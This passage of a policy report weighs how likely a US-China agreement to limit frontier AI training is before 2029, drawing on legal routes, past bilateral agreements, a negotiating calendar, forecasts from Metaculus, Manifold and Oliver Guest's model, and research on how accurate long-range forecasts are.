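A promise to China would not by itself stop an American company from training a model. Mulligan distinguishes treaty provisions that courts can enforce directly from those that bind the United States internationally but need a further law before US courts can apply them. A limit on AI training would very likely be the second kind, because someone would have to write the detailed rules and penalties.

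Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces how the administration came to control releases informally. Trump's order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but the export controls on Anthropic followed ten days later. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it.

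The centre, which is critical of Trump, argues that he now runs a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. The sequence of events suggests that such a system exists in practice, although OpenAI did not refuse, so it is unclear what would have happened if it had. Trump might therefore be able to limit deployment under an agreement with China just by asking companies to comply, at least until one took him to court.

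The government would then need a legal basis. Export controls cover the transfer of technology to foreigners, which fits a rule against releasing weights reasonably well, though a developer might argue that publishing weights is protected speech. They do not obviously cover an American company that trains a model in Texas for its own use. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national security, to make companies report large training runs, but forbidding the runs would stretch that law much further. Emergency economic powers look no safer, since on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under them (*US-China nach dem APEC-Gipfel*, 2026, a German investors' summary).

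A lasting limit on training would therefore probably need a new law. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* describes one bill, the GAAIA, that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation rulemaking power and would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to audits. The Center for American Progress mentions two others, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. None of these bills needs China's consent, but any of them could supply some of the authority to carry out a US-China agreement. They face the same 60-vote hurdle in the Senate, and before the election Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, so he would have to support this law in particular.

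### Approval in China

Under China's 1990 treaty law, an agreement's importance determines who approves it. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which usually meets every two months, ratifies political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves less important agreements, and ministries can conclude routine ones themselves. A binding limit on AI would probably go to the Standing Committee, while a technical agreement on testing might need only the State Council's approval.

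The Standing Committee follows the Communist Party's leadership, so its vote would be a formality if Xi wanted the agreement. A delay would more likely mean that he did not want it. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it. The United States has not ratified it either, because the Senate rejected it in 1999.

### What the two countries have agreed before

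Washington and Beijing have concluded agreements in every form except a major arms treaty. The six below are the closest to what an AI agreement might look like.

| Agreement | Form | Main promise | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, 1979 | executive agreement | cooperation in research | long cooperation, with US complaints about access to data |
| Civil nuclear cooperation, 1985 | executive agreement, with conditions set by Congress | peaceful use of nuclear technology | US withheld exports until 1998 |
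| Military encounters, 2014 | non-binding memoranda | safe conduct by ships and aircraft | many unsafe interceptions |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | political commitment | no state theft of business secrets for companies' benefit | large fall in break-ins, later reversed |
| Phase One trade deal, 2020 | executive agreement | $200 billion of extra Chinese purchases | about 58 per cent of the total target |
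| Trade truce, 2025–26 | parallel national measures | suspension of tariffs and export controls | mostly kept, with some purchases short |

The 1979 science agreement shows how the scope for technical cooperation has narrowed. The two governments used to renew it about every five years. When it came up for renewal in August 2023, they needed almost 16 months and two short extensions to agree on a new version, which they signed in December 2024. The new version covers only basic research, and the State Department said it excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Officials who wanted to exchange methods for testing frontier models would therefore need a separate agreement.

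The nuclear cooperation agreement went largely unused for its first 12 years. Congress let it take effect in December 1985 but barred exports until the president certified that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons. Bill Clinton certified this in January 1998, after China had promised not to start new nuclear projects with Iran. Beijing accepted a restriction on its own exports in return for American technology, but the process took so long that a similar condition would prevent an AI agreement from being implemented before 2029.

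#### Conduct at sea and in the air

In 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters between their ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Beijing blamed American surveillance flights near its coast. The figures are one-sided and don't show how many encounters went well, but the rules evidently did not prevent a sharp deterioration. China had also cut off several military channels in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

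#### Hacking

The 2015 promise on hacking is the nearest precedent for a quick political commitment on AI. In late August 2015, American officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had benefited from stolen secrets. Xi sent his security chief to Washington in September. On 25 September, he and Barack Obama announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support such theft for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage.

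FireEye, an American security company, counted about 60 network break-ins by China-based groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. Most of that decline came before the 2015 commitment. It began around the middle of 2014, after the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers and while Xi was reorganising the armed forces. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the commitment, and prosecutors charged two more hackers that December. The threat of sanctions produced a specific written commitment in under a month, but that commitment probably explains only a small part of the decline.

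#### Trade

Phase One had more legal force and clearer numerical targets. China promised that its purchases of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 would exceed 2017 levels by at least $200 billion. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found that it bought about 58 per cent of the promised total, and none of the extra $200 billion. Farm purchases reached 83 per cent of their target and energy only 37 per cent. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max explain part of the shortfall. The agreement left disputes to officials of the two countries and allowed retaliation, which Washington never used.

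The binding Phase One trade deal fell far short of its targets, while the non-binding promise on hacking coincided with better conduct. An AI limit would differ from Phase One because a government can more easily order a company not to release a model than increase importers' demand for American gas. But even if officials can measure compliance exactly, the limit will not help if the other side does not respond to a measured breach.

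The current truce dates from the Busan meeting of October 2025. Each government suspends its own measures for a fixed period, without a joint law or treaty. On 9 November 2026 China announced that it would keep certain measures suspended for two more months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent said in September that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. At the Washington summit, the two governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and settled plans for American coal, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

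Trump and Xi could copy this arrangement for AI. Each government would order its companies to withhold the weights of frontier models for, say, six months, and extend the order if the other did. This could start and end quickly. The earlier 2025 truce nearly collapsed when each government accused the other of breaking it with new export controls, so for an AI version they would need to agree in advance whether new chip restrictions counted as a breach.

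### Nuclear weapons and other strategic technology

China has consistently refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it wants those two to make substantial cuts first. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* cites this gap as the reason Beijing has less incentive to negotiate. At Shenzhen, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers, neither of which would limit China's arsenal.

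American and Chinese officials held a rare round of arms control consultations in Washington in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. Another arms sale, or a crisis over the island, could stop AI talks too. China still made a concession after the suspension. In September 2024 it declined to sign a non-binding pledge in Seoul on human control of nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported, but it accepted the Lima statement two months later. Beijing may find it easier to make such a concession directly to an American president.

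The United States and China have never made a bilateral agreement to cap a strategic weapon that both possess. Their 1998 promise not to aim nuclear missiles at each other put no limit on the missiles themselves, and either side could have reversed it in minutes. Both countries have joined the global bans on biological and chemical weapons, and both belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty, which the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) describes as the cornerstone of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, lets both countries keep their nuclear arsenals.

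They have, however, agreed to stop a strategic technology from reaching others. In October 1994 China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and the United States lifted sanctions on satellite technology in return. Washington later accused Chinese companies of supplying missile parts to Pakistan and imposed new sanctions in 2001. A joint rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would be more like this bargain than like a nuclear treaty. Each country would keep its own models and restrict who else could have them, which fits Bessent's stated aim of keeping them from non-state actors. The missile case suggests that China can accept such a rule in return for concessions. It also shows how a government can dispute what its companies have sold, although published weights would be harder to deny.

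### The calendar

The dates already known fall unevenly across the next two years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami |
| 3 January 2027 | new Congress meets |
| 10 January 2027 | trade truce expires |
| autumn 2027 | Chinese Communist Party's 21st congress |
| November 2027 | APEC summit in Vietnam |
| January 2028 | presidential election in Taiwan |
| March 2028 | China appoints a new government |
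| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election |

If Xi attends the Miami summit, he and Trump will have a few weeks left to save the truce. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was trimming the summit's agenda to make room for the two leaders. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), which draws on press reports from early December, lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the subjects for their meeting.

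If the truce lapses on 10 January, China's suspended controls on rare earths and an extra 24 per cent tariff on American goods would take effect again. Officials who now handle both trade and AI would then have little time for AI. Extending the truce again would be easier and would require few concessions from either leader. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* also reports that China will require export licences for certain robots from 29 December, and that Reuters expects restrictions on selected AI products to follow. If those restrictions covered model weights, Beijing would already have a legal means of banning their publication. But the restrictions could just as easily be a bargaining chip in the trade dispute.

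The party congress will dominate Chinese politics for much of 2027, since it chooses the leadership for the following five years. Xi has no fixed term limit and may well continue, but his negotiators may be replaced. He Lifeng will be 72 that autumn, past the party's customary retirement age, and government posts change in March 2028. An agreement that depended on his working relationship with Bessent would be easier to finish before then. Chinese officials will also be reluctant to propose a concession to Washington while colleagues are competing for promotion.

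Beijing still has a reason to hurry. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an essay in the American journal of that name, describes a quiet consensus in Beijing that US hostility will return after Trump leaves office, if not before, and that China should therefore secure lasting gains while he is president. The summary lists China's aims as trade deals, investment and fewer American weapons for Taiwan. AI is not among them, though an AI limit that came with looser chip controls might serve the same purpose.

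### When talks would have to start

The table below uses earlier agreements to give a rough timetable for each legal form. The treaty row uses the ten months New START took from signature to entry into force, and the row for approval by both houses uses the four months the SALT I interim agreement took. The last two columns show when talks would have to begin if they lasted as long as the New START talks (11 months) or the SALT talks (30 months).

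| Form | Latest signature | Start, at New START's pace | Start, at SALT's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | early March 2028 | April 2027 | August 2025 |
| Executive agreement approved by both houses | August 2028 | October 2027 | February 2026 |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | December 2028 | February 2028 | mid-2026 |

If negotiations took as long as SALT, it would already be too late to complete any binding agreement before 2029. At New START's pace, formal negotiations on a treaty would have to open within about four months of the Miami summit. For an agreement approved by both houses of Congress, the deadline to open negotiations falls in the middle of China's party congress season, and senators would have to vote during or just after an election campaign. A president acting alone has the most time. The Phase One trade deal took a little over 13 months from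 the truce that opened the talks to the signing ceremony, so at that pace talks would have to start by November 2027.

If any of these agreements limited training, Congress would probably also have to pass a law binding American developers. It could do so during the talks, but Trump would then be asking for votes on a deal that did not yet exist.

A political commitment has no such timetable. The hacking promise took less than a month, so two willing leaders could in principle begin talks as late as November 2028. But Trump would be an outgoing president by then, so the last good occasions are leaders' meetings held before the final months of the American campaign. Neither government has yet announced any for 2028.

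## What forecasters have estimated

The most direct published forecast is a 9 per cent chance that the US and China will reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. It comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates for future events. By 4 June 2026, 144 users had answered this question, while similar questions have usually drawn fewer than 30.

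These forecasters knew about the May summit in Beijing and the planned AI dialogue. Their 9 per cent estimate does not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face, the incident channel or Trump's promise of "joint guardrails", which all came later.

The question's title leaves open whether a political commitment would count. If it would, 9 per cent is the estimated chance of a formal limit of any kind, and the chance of a binding one must be lower. If only a binding agreement counts, the chance of any formal limit must be higher than 9 per cent.

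Metaculus users also thought the United States was unlikely to restrict AI on its own. They estimated a 40 per cent chance that it would restrict computing capacity before 2050. They put the chance of the US government taking control of an American AI company or project before 2029 at 23 per cent, more than twice the chance of a limit agreed with China.

### The effect of passing time

A forecast with a fixed deadline should normally fall as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. Metaculus's 9 per cent forecast of 4 June 2026 covered the roughly 2.58 years to 1 January 2029. If an agreement is equally likely at any time in that period, 9 per cent in total means about 3.6 per cent a year. On 4 December 2026 about 2.08 years remained, and the same annual rate gives a probability of about 7 per cent (1 − 0.964^2.08). The 7 per cent is calculated from the June forecast and is not a newer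 Metaculus forecast.

Most of the chance probably falls in 2027 and 2028, because the two governments had not begun to negotiate a limit in June and few forecasters can have expected one by December. If so, the past six months should hardly have changed their estimate. Without any news, the figure would therefore be between 7 and 9 per cent.

Trump has started to speak in favour of AI guardrails, but the Shenzhen meeting produced no text on them.

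### Signing a treaty and being bound by one

An older Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), concerns treaties that control or monitor AI development. A nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, requires only that both countries sign. The table shows the forecasts for the start of 2030.

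| Date of forecast | Both are party to a treaty | Both have signed a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20% | no figure |
| December 2024 | 20% | 35% |
| July 2025 | 19% | no figure |
| August 2025 | 16% | 26% |

A country can sign a treaty without becoming a party to it, as the United States and China both did with the 1996 nuclear test ban, so signing should be more likely than becoming a party. The December 2024 figures imply a 57 per cent chance (20 divided by 35) that both countries would be bound by an AI treaty before 2030 if they signed one before then.

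In December 2024, forecasters put the chance of signature by 2035 at 58 per cent, but the chance that both countries would be party to a treaty by 2040 at only 37 per cent. Together, these figures imply that if the two countries signed a treaty by 2035, there would be a chance of more than a third that at least one of them was still not bound in 2040. The US Senate could cause such a delay, but part of the gap is probably unrelated to treaty law and may simply reflect disagreement between small groups of different people. Only 19 people had answered the signature question on Metaculus by January 2025. In August 2025 it had 26 forecasters and the question on being party had 22, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, which collects both questions.

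Some of the decline in the table is due to there being less time left to reach an agreement. At a constant yearly chance, the October 2024 forecast of 20 per cent would have fallen to about 17 per cent by August 2025, close to the actual 16. The signature forecast fell from 35 to 26 per cent, while the passing of time alone would have reduced it to about 31. Either its forecasters became more pessimistic after Trump returned to office, or the group had partly changed.

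These treaty questions measure something slightly different from the 9 per cent. They are easier to satisfy because a treaty that "monitors" AI could require each government only to report large training runs, not to limit them, and because they allow an extra year. But they require a treaty, which is harder to conclude than a political commitment. These differences may roughly cancel out. The August 2025 estimate of 16 per cent works out at about 3.9 per cent a year, close to the 3.6 per cent a year implied by the newer question.

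### Smaller markets

On Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Few people trade in its markets on AI agreements, so a single bet can move the price a long way.

Manifold's question *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23 per cent on 25 March 2026, with nine traders. It covers a halt or strict limit on training the most advanced systems before 2034, and voluntary promises do not count. An agreement that includes the United States, China, the European Union and Britain would qualify. A moratorium adopted by a US-led coalition that threatened countries refusing to join would also qualify, so the 23 per cent includes some scenarios in which China agrees to nothing.

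Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* includes a bet that at least the United States and China will sign, before 2027, an agreement that restricts frontier AI research to reduce the risk of human extinction. It stood at 6 per cent on 10 March 2026, with ten traders, down from 9 per cent three days earlier. The fall reflects the small size of the market more than any change in diplomacy. The bet will resolve to no unless the two governments sign such an agreement in the next four weeks.

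The weakest estimate comes from Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark*. On 9 May 2026 the market showed a 25 per cent chance of a joint commitment to a specific AI safety test by the end of 2027, but nobody had placed a bet. The automated system that created the market put the chance at 7 per cent, on the grounds that shared technical standards are much rarer than general statements. Two separate, nearly identical statements would count if the governments released them within 24 hours of each other. The lists of results from September show that the two sides can coordinate wording in that way, but do not name a test.

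The table converts the forecasts to annual probabilities so that they can be compared despite their different deadlines. It omits the market that had no traders.

| Platform and event | Date | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters or traders | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: agreement to limit frontier AI | June 2026 | before 2029 | 9% | 144 | 4% |
| Metaculus: both party to an AI treaty | August 2025 | before 2030 | 16% | 22 | 4% |
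| Metaculus: AI treaty signed by both | August 2025 | before 2030 | 26% | 26 | 7% |
| Manifold: enforced moratorium | March 2026 | before 2034 | 23% | 9 (thin) | 3% |
| Manifold: signed limit on frontier research | March 2026 | before 2027 | 6% | 10 (thin) | 7% |

The yearly chances all lie between 3 and 7 per cent, but their order makes little sense. An enforced moratorium is much harder to achieve than any agreement to limit frontier AI, yet its yearly chance is almost the same. The estimate from 144 forecasters deserves far more weight than those from the two thinly traded markets.

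### Related forecasts

Forecasters have been more optimistic about cooperation that does not require China's consent. On 19 July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for a new international organisation focused on AI safety before 2029 stood at 35 per cent, with 86 forecasters. The organisation would need at least three G7 members, but it would not need to include China or have any power to limit AI. Among other factors, users listed American opposition to international oversight, which lowers the chance, and AI-related disasters, which could raise it by forcing governments to cooperate.

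On an earlier Metaculus question, 11 forecasters gave an AI treaty by 2025 a 1 per cent chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its Chinese owner to sell it, and 5 per cent otherwise. The ban or forced sale happened, and no treaty was reached. Eleven forecasters are too few to establish the size of the effect, but a dispute over one technology plausibly makes agreement on another harder.

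The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, took up US-China risks with a more select group. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, reported estimates from Metaculus's professional forecasters, who rank in the top 2 per cent of users. The project was meant to find out which confidence-building measures between nuclear powers might work, though its opening round did not include a forecast of any agreement. It looked at what could go wrong instead. The median forecasts were:

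- a 19 per cent chance of an air or sea incident between US and Chinese forces, with military casualties, before 2028
- a 27 per cent chance that Chinese troops would enter foreign or contested territory before 2028 and that at least five people would die in the fighting
- a 5 per cent chance that China would abandon its promise not to use nuclear weapons first by 2028

The incident forecast matters most for an AI limit because a deadly clash could end the AI talks. Beijing has broken off military and nuclear talks over much less. The professionals' 19 per cent, spread evenly over the period, is nearly 4 per cent a year, about the chance that the larger Metaculus group in 2026 gave to a limit on frontier AI. The professionals made their estimate four years ago, though, and might give a different one today.

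### Guest's model

Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, published a more detailed forecast in 2023. He estimated what would have to happen before a US-China agreement and how long it would take, rather than giving one probability for a fixed date.

He had in mind a strict agreement that would bar governments and companies from training runs with a high chance of producing powerful AI that acts against its makers' intentions. Since nobody can measure that chance directly, the rules would rely on signs such as the size of a run or the use of reinforcement learning. Inspectors and devices built into chips would check compliance, and members would cooperate to keep AI chips out of non-member countries. The agreement resembles the draft by Scher and colleagues more than the short political commitment that Trump and Xi could make at a summit.

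Guest gave a 90 per cent chance that such an agreement would require a "risk awareness moment" among policymakers in at least one of the two countries, and a 60 per cent chance that it would require one among the general public in at least one of them. He defined this as the point after which a group is so worried about extreme AI risks that extreme countermeasures become possible, meaning measures that were politically unthinkable beforehand or that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. One worried country might be enough, because it could pay the other to join. He also expected concern to spread, with a 70 per cent chance that China's policymakers would reach this point within a year of America's.

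His main estimate is that serious negotiations would follow in about 40 per cent of cases. It assumes that policymakers and the public in both countries have already become that worried, and that at least ten people in AI governance work mainly on bringing the agreement about. He multiplied two probabilities:

0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The 0.6 is the chance that the United States and its allies would informally agree on what they wanted from China. Guest thought that the high perceived danger would push them towards agreement, but that they might distrust China or want to keep the freedom to train powerful models. The 0.7 is the chance that the United States and its allies would then start serious talks with China. The main risk at that stage was that bargaining would fail, for instance because one side refused adequate inspections.

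Guest defined serious talks as those in which all sides wanted an agreement so much that they would eventually reach one, unless a catastrophe or a loss of control over AI came first. The 40 per cent is therefore close to an estimate of the chance of an eventual agreement if everyone is already alarmed. It does not account for how likely they are to become alarmed, and it has no deadline.

#### How long talks would take

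Guest estimated the duration by taking a weighted average across five reference classes, which are sets of past agreements that might resemble the future one.

| Past agreements | Weight | Mean duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian strategic nuclear agreements | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on main types of nuclear weapons (SALT I, INF and the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 20% | 3.9 |
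| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 0.34 + 0.78 + 1.88 + 0.58 + 0.96, or about 4.5 years.

More than 40 per cent of that total comes from the safeguards agreements, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. These agreements are a questionable guide, since many of the countries had no weapons programme to give up and little reason to hurry. The other four classes average 3.3 years.

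The durations also start and end at different points. For nuclear arms control, Guest counted from the start of formal talks to signature. For multilateral agreements he counted from the first written proposal, and for safeguards from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its agreement took effect. He gave multilateral agreements half the total weight, although he expected the decisive talks to be essentially bilateral. Some agreements belong to more than one class, as Guest acknowledges, so the five averages are not independent evidence.

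He then adjusted the 4.5 years for the circumstances of an AI agreement. Frightened leaders should negotiate faster than those in his historical cases, AI might help negotiators find compromises, and researchers could prepare proposals in advance. But AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War. His final estimate was four years from the risk awareness moment to signature, with a 90 per cent chance that it would take between two and eight.

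### Applying the model to 2029

Guest did not calculate the chance of an agreement by a particular date, but his numbers are enough to do so. He imagined the duration as roughly lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. This suits negotiations because they cannot take less than no time but sometimes drag on for many years. With a median of four years and a 90 per cent range from two to eight, the chance of signature within t years is

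P = Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.42)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The 0.42 sets the spread. It is the logarithm of 2 divided by 1.645, because the range runs from half the median to double the median and 1.645 standard deviations on each side cover 90 per cent of a bell curve.

If the risk awareness moment came in December 2026, 2.08 years would remain. The formula gives

Φ(ln(2.08/4) / 0.42) = Φ(−1.55) ≈ 0.06

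If the talks were serious, the chance of an agreement being signed before 2029 would then be 6 per cent. Multiplying this by Guest's 40 per cent gives an overall chance of 2 to 3 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other starting dates.

| Risk awareness moment | Years left before 2029 | Signed in time, if talks are serious | After the 40% chance of serious talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 2.5 | 12% | 5% |
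| December 2026 | 2.1 | 6% | 2–3% |
| July 2027 | 1.5 | 1% | under 1% |

July 2026 is the month of the break-in at Hugging Face, the most obvious candidate for an event that changed policymakers' minds. Each result assumes that this change came on the date shown. For someone who thinks there is only an even chance that it came in December 2026, the estimate in that row halves to about 1 per cent.

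The results depend heavily on the four-year median. A three-year median with the same relative spread, counting from December 2026, would give 19 per cent for serious talks and about 8 per cent overall. A follow-up to Guest's work from the Bristol AI Safety Centre initially used an estimate of one to two years before adopting his estimate of four.

If talks that began in December 2026 took one to two years, they would almost certainly finish before the deadline, and the overall chance would be close to the full 40 per cent. A forecaster who accepts the rest of Guest's model could therefore estimate 2 per cent or nearly 40 per cent, depending on how fast they expect frightened governments to negotiate.

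Guest's agreement is also much stricter than a formal limit has to be. He thought weaker versions, such as rules for only some training runs, might not need a risk awareness moment, because governments could justify them by concerns they already have. A joint ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models could be one such version. The 2 to 3 per cent is a rough estimate for a verified limit on training, so it is consistent with the 9 per cent on Metaculus for a looser agreement.

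### Whether the risk awareness moment has come

The Bristol follow-up estimated when policymakers would become sufficiently worried, a "risk awareness moment". It put the chance that this was already happening at 44 per cent for the United States and gave two figures for China, 54 and 57 per cent. If it had not yet happened, the follow-up gave a 60 per cent chance that it would by 2026. Together, the American figures imply a 78 per cent chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026 (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.6).

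Some of the developments behind the 60 per cent estimate have occurred. The follow-up predicted alarming incidents and large jumps in capability, and both came in 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. The follow-up also predicted that more people who understood AI safety would rise within government, but the White House's removal of the new head of CAISI is evidence against this.

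The leaders of some AI companies may have had their risk awareness moment. They paused expensive training and called for the whole industry to slow down, which few would have predicted in 2023. Policymakers reacted differently. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Standard's *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit* (2026). The same month, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that Americans had reached no consensus on what, if anything, to do about AI.

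Since then, Trump has promised guardrails and a Democratic representative has called for an urgent pause. However, few members of Congress openly support a pause even now, and the administration's accord with the companies is still voluntary.

Chinese policymakers do not seem to have reached that point either. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI "the main battleground" of global competition, according to The Standard. Czin saw deep suspicion in China that any talks on restraint were a trap to slow the country down. Liu Chong's proposal for shared conditions on training came from a think tank tied to Chen's ministry, so officials there may be hearing both views.

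On this evidence, the 60 per cent forecast has probably not come true, with less than a month of 2026 left. It allowed a 40 per cent chance of this outcome, so a miss would not make it a bad forecast. It is also hard to score, because Guest's definition requires only that extreme measures become possible, and nobody can observe that directly until a government seriously considers one. The follow-up also left out public opinion, although Guest's 40 per cent assumes that the public in both countries is alarmed.

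Unlike Guest's estimate, the follow-up's overall figure of at least 40 per cent is the chance that there would be enough time to put his agreement into effect before it stopped being useful. That depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy, for which the follow-up used a 2023 review with a median date of 2045. An agreement signed in the 2030s could still be in time, so the figure does not support a 40 per cent chance of a limit before 2029.

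## How far such forecasts can be trusted

Metaculus's 9 per cent forecast had a horizon of about two and a half years, but most of the good evidence on forecasters' accuracy concerns events only months away. The few studies of longer-range forecasts mostly cover slower-moving questions than whether two rivals will agree to limit a new technology.

### Accuracy over months and years

The best-known test is a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the project recruited thousands of volunteers online, combined their probabilities and picked out the most accurate 2 per cent as "superforecasters". The combined forecasts beat a plain average of ordinary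 forecasters by more than 60 per cent. They also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts, who could see classified information, by 25 to 30 per cent.

The tournament showed that forecasting skill exists and lasts, since about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept that status the following year. It shows much less about distant events. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, notes that most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the likelier outcome. Superforecasters were clearly better than chance at that range, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Anyone can answer a question on Metaculus, so its forecast for an AI agreement may be closer in accuracy to those of ordinary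 forecasters.

Tetlock had earlier asked experts to forecast politics and economics up to 25 years ahead, and he later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than that phrase had led him to expect. The scores in the Open Philanthropy review imply that experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead and about 16 points on questions mostly three to five years ahead. Accuracy fell little partly because it was modest to begin with. Experts also had trouble predicting changes of government policy better than simple extrapolation from past frequencies did, and an AI limit would require both countries to change policy at once.

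In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored two sets of forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 by a total of 47 forecasters. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group, whose 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions.

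The table gives their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The "no change" columns show the score for always giving a probability of zero.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: no change | Borders: all | Borders: no change |
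|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, but the forecasters still beat a prediction of "no change" by a wide margin at 10 and 25 years. At five years, the period closest to the one that matters for AI, nuclear specialists only matched that prediction. They had little change to predict by then, since only one of the 42 nuclear forecasts came true within five years.

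Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, also says most of the questions were probably easy. And the study cannot test whether single-digit probabilities are accurate, because forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, rounding 3 per cent to zero and 9 per cent to 10. Zeros made up 65 per cent of answers.

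The direction of the errors also varied by subject. Five years out, forecasters on average put the chance of nuclear proliferation about 2 percentage points too high and the chance of border changes about 3 points too low. These averages rest on one proliferation event and four border changes, so they are weak evidence of any general tendency to expect too much or too little change in world politics.

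### Forecasts of agreements

Tetlock's experts also forecast whether states would ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. That question is closer to the AI one, but the 2024 study scored only the forecasts on weapons and borders. The Good Judgment Project asked about many agreements, but over short periods. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues) lists the project's questions for the first three years with their dates. None of the listed questions about a new agreement between rival states stayed open for a full year.

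The dates are still informative, because several agreements came well after the deadline in the question.

| Agreement | Period the question was open | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| Iran and six powers on the Arak reactor | April to May 2014 | July 2015 |
| End of Trans-Pacific Partnership trade talks | February to April 2014 | October 2015 |
| Colombia's peace with the FARC rebels | October 2013 to April 2014 | 2016 |
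| South Korea–Japan intelligence pact | December 2013 to February 2014 | November 2016 |

A forecaster who gave each of these a low probability would have scored well, even if they had wrongly believed that the talks would fail. A low probability would also have scored well for the US-EU trade partnership on the same list, which never came about. A good record on short deadlines therefore shows that agreements usually take longer than a few months, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will happen within two years.

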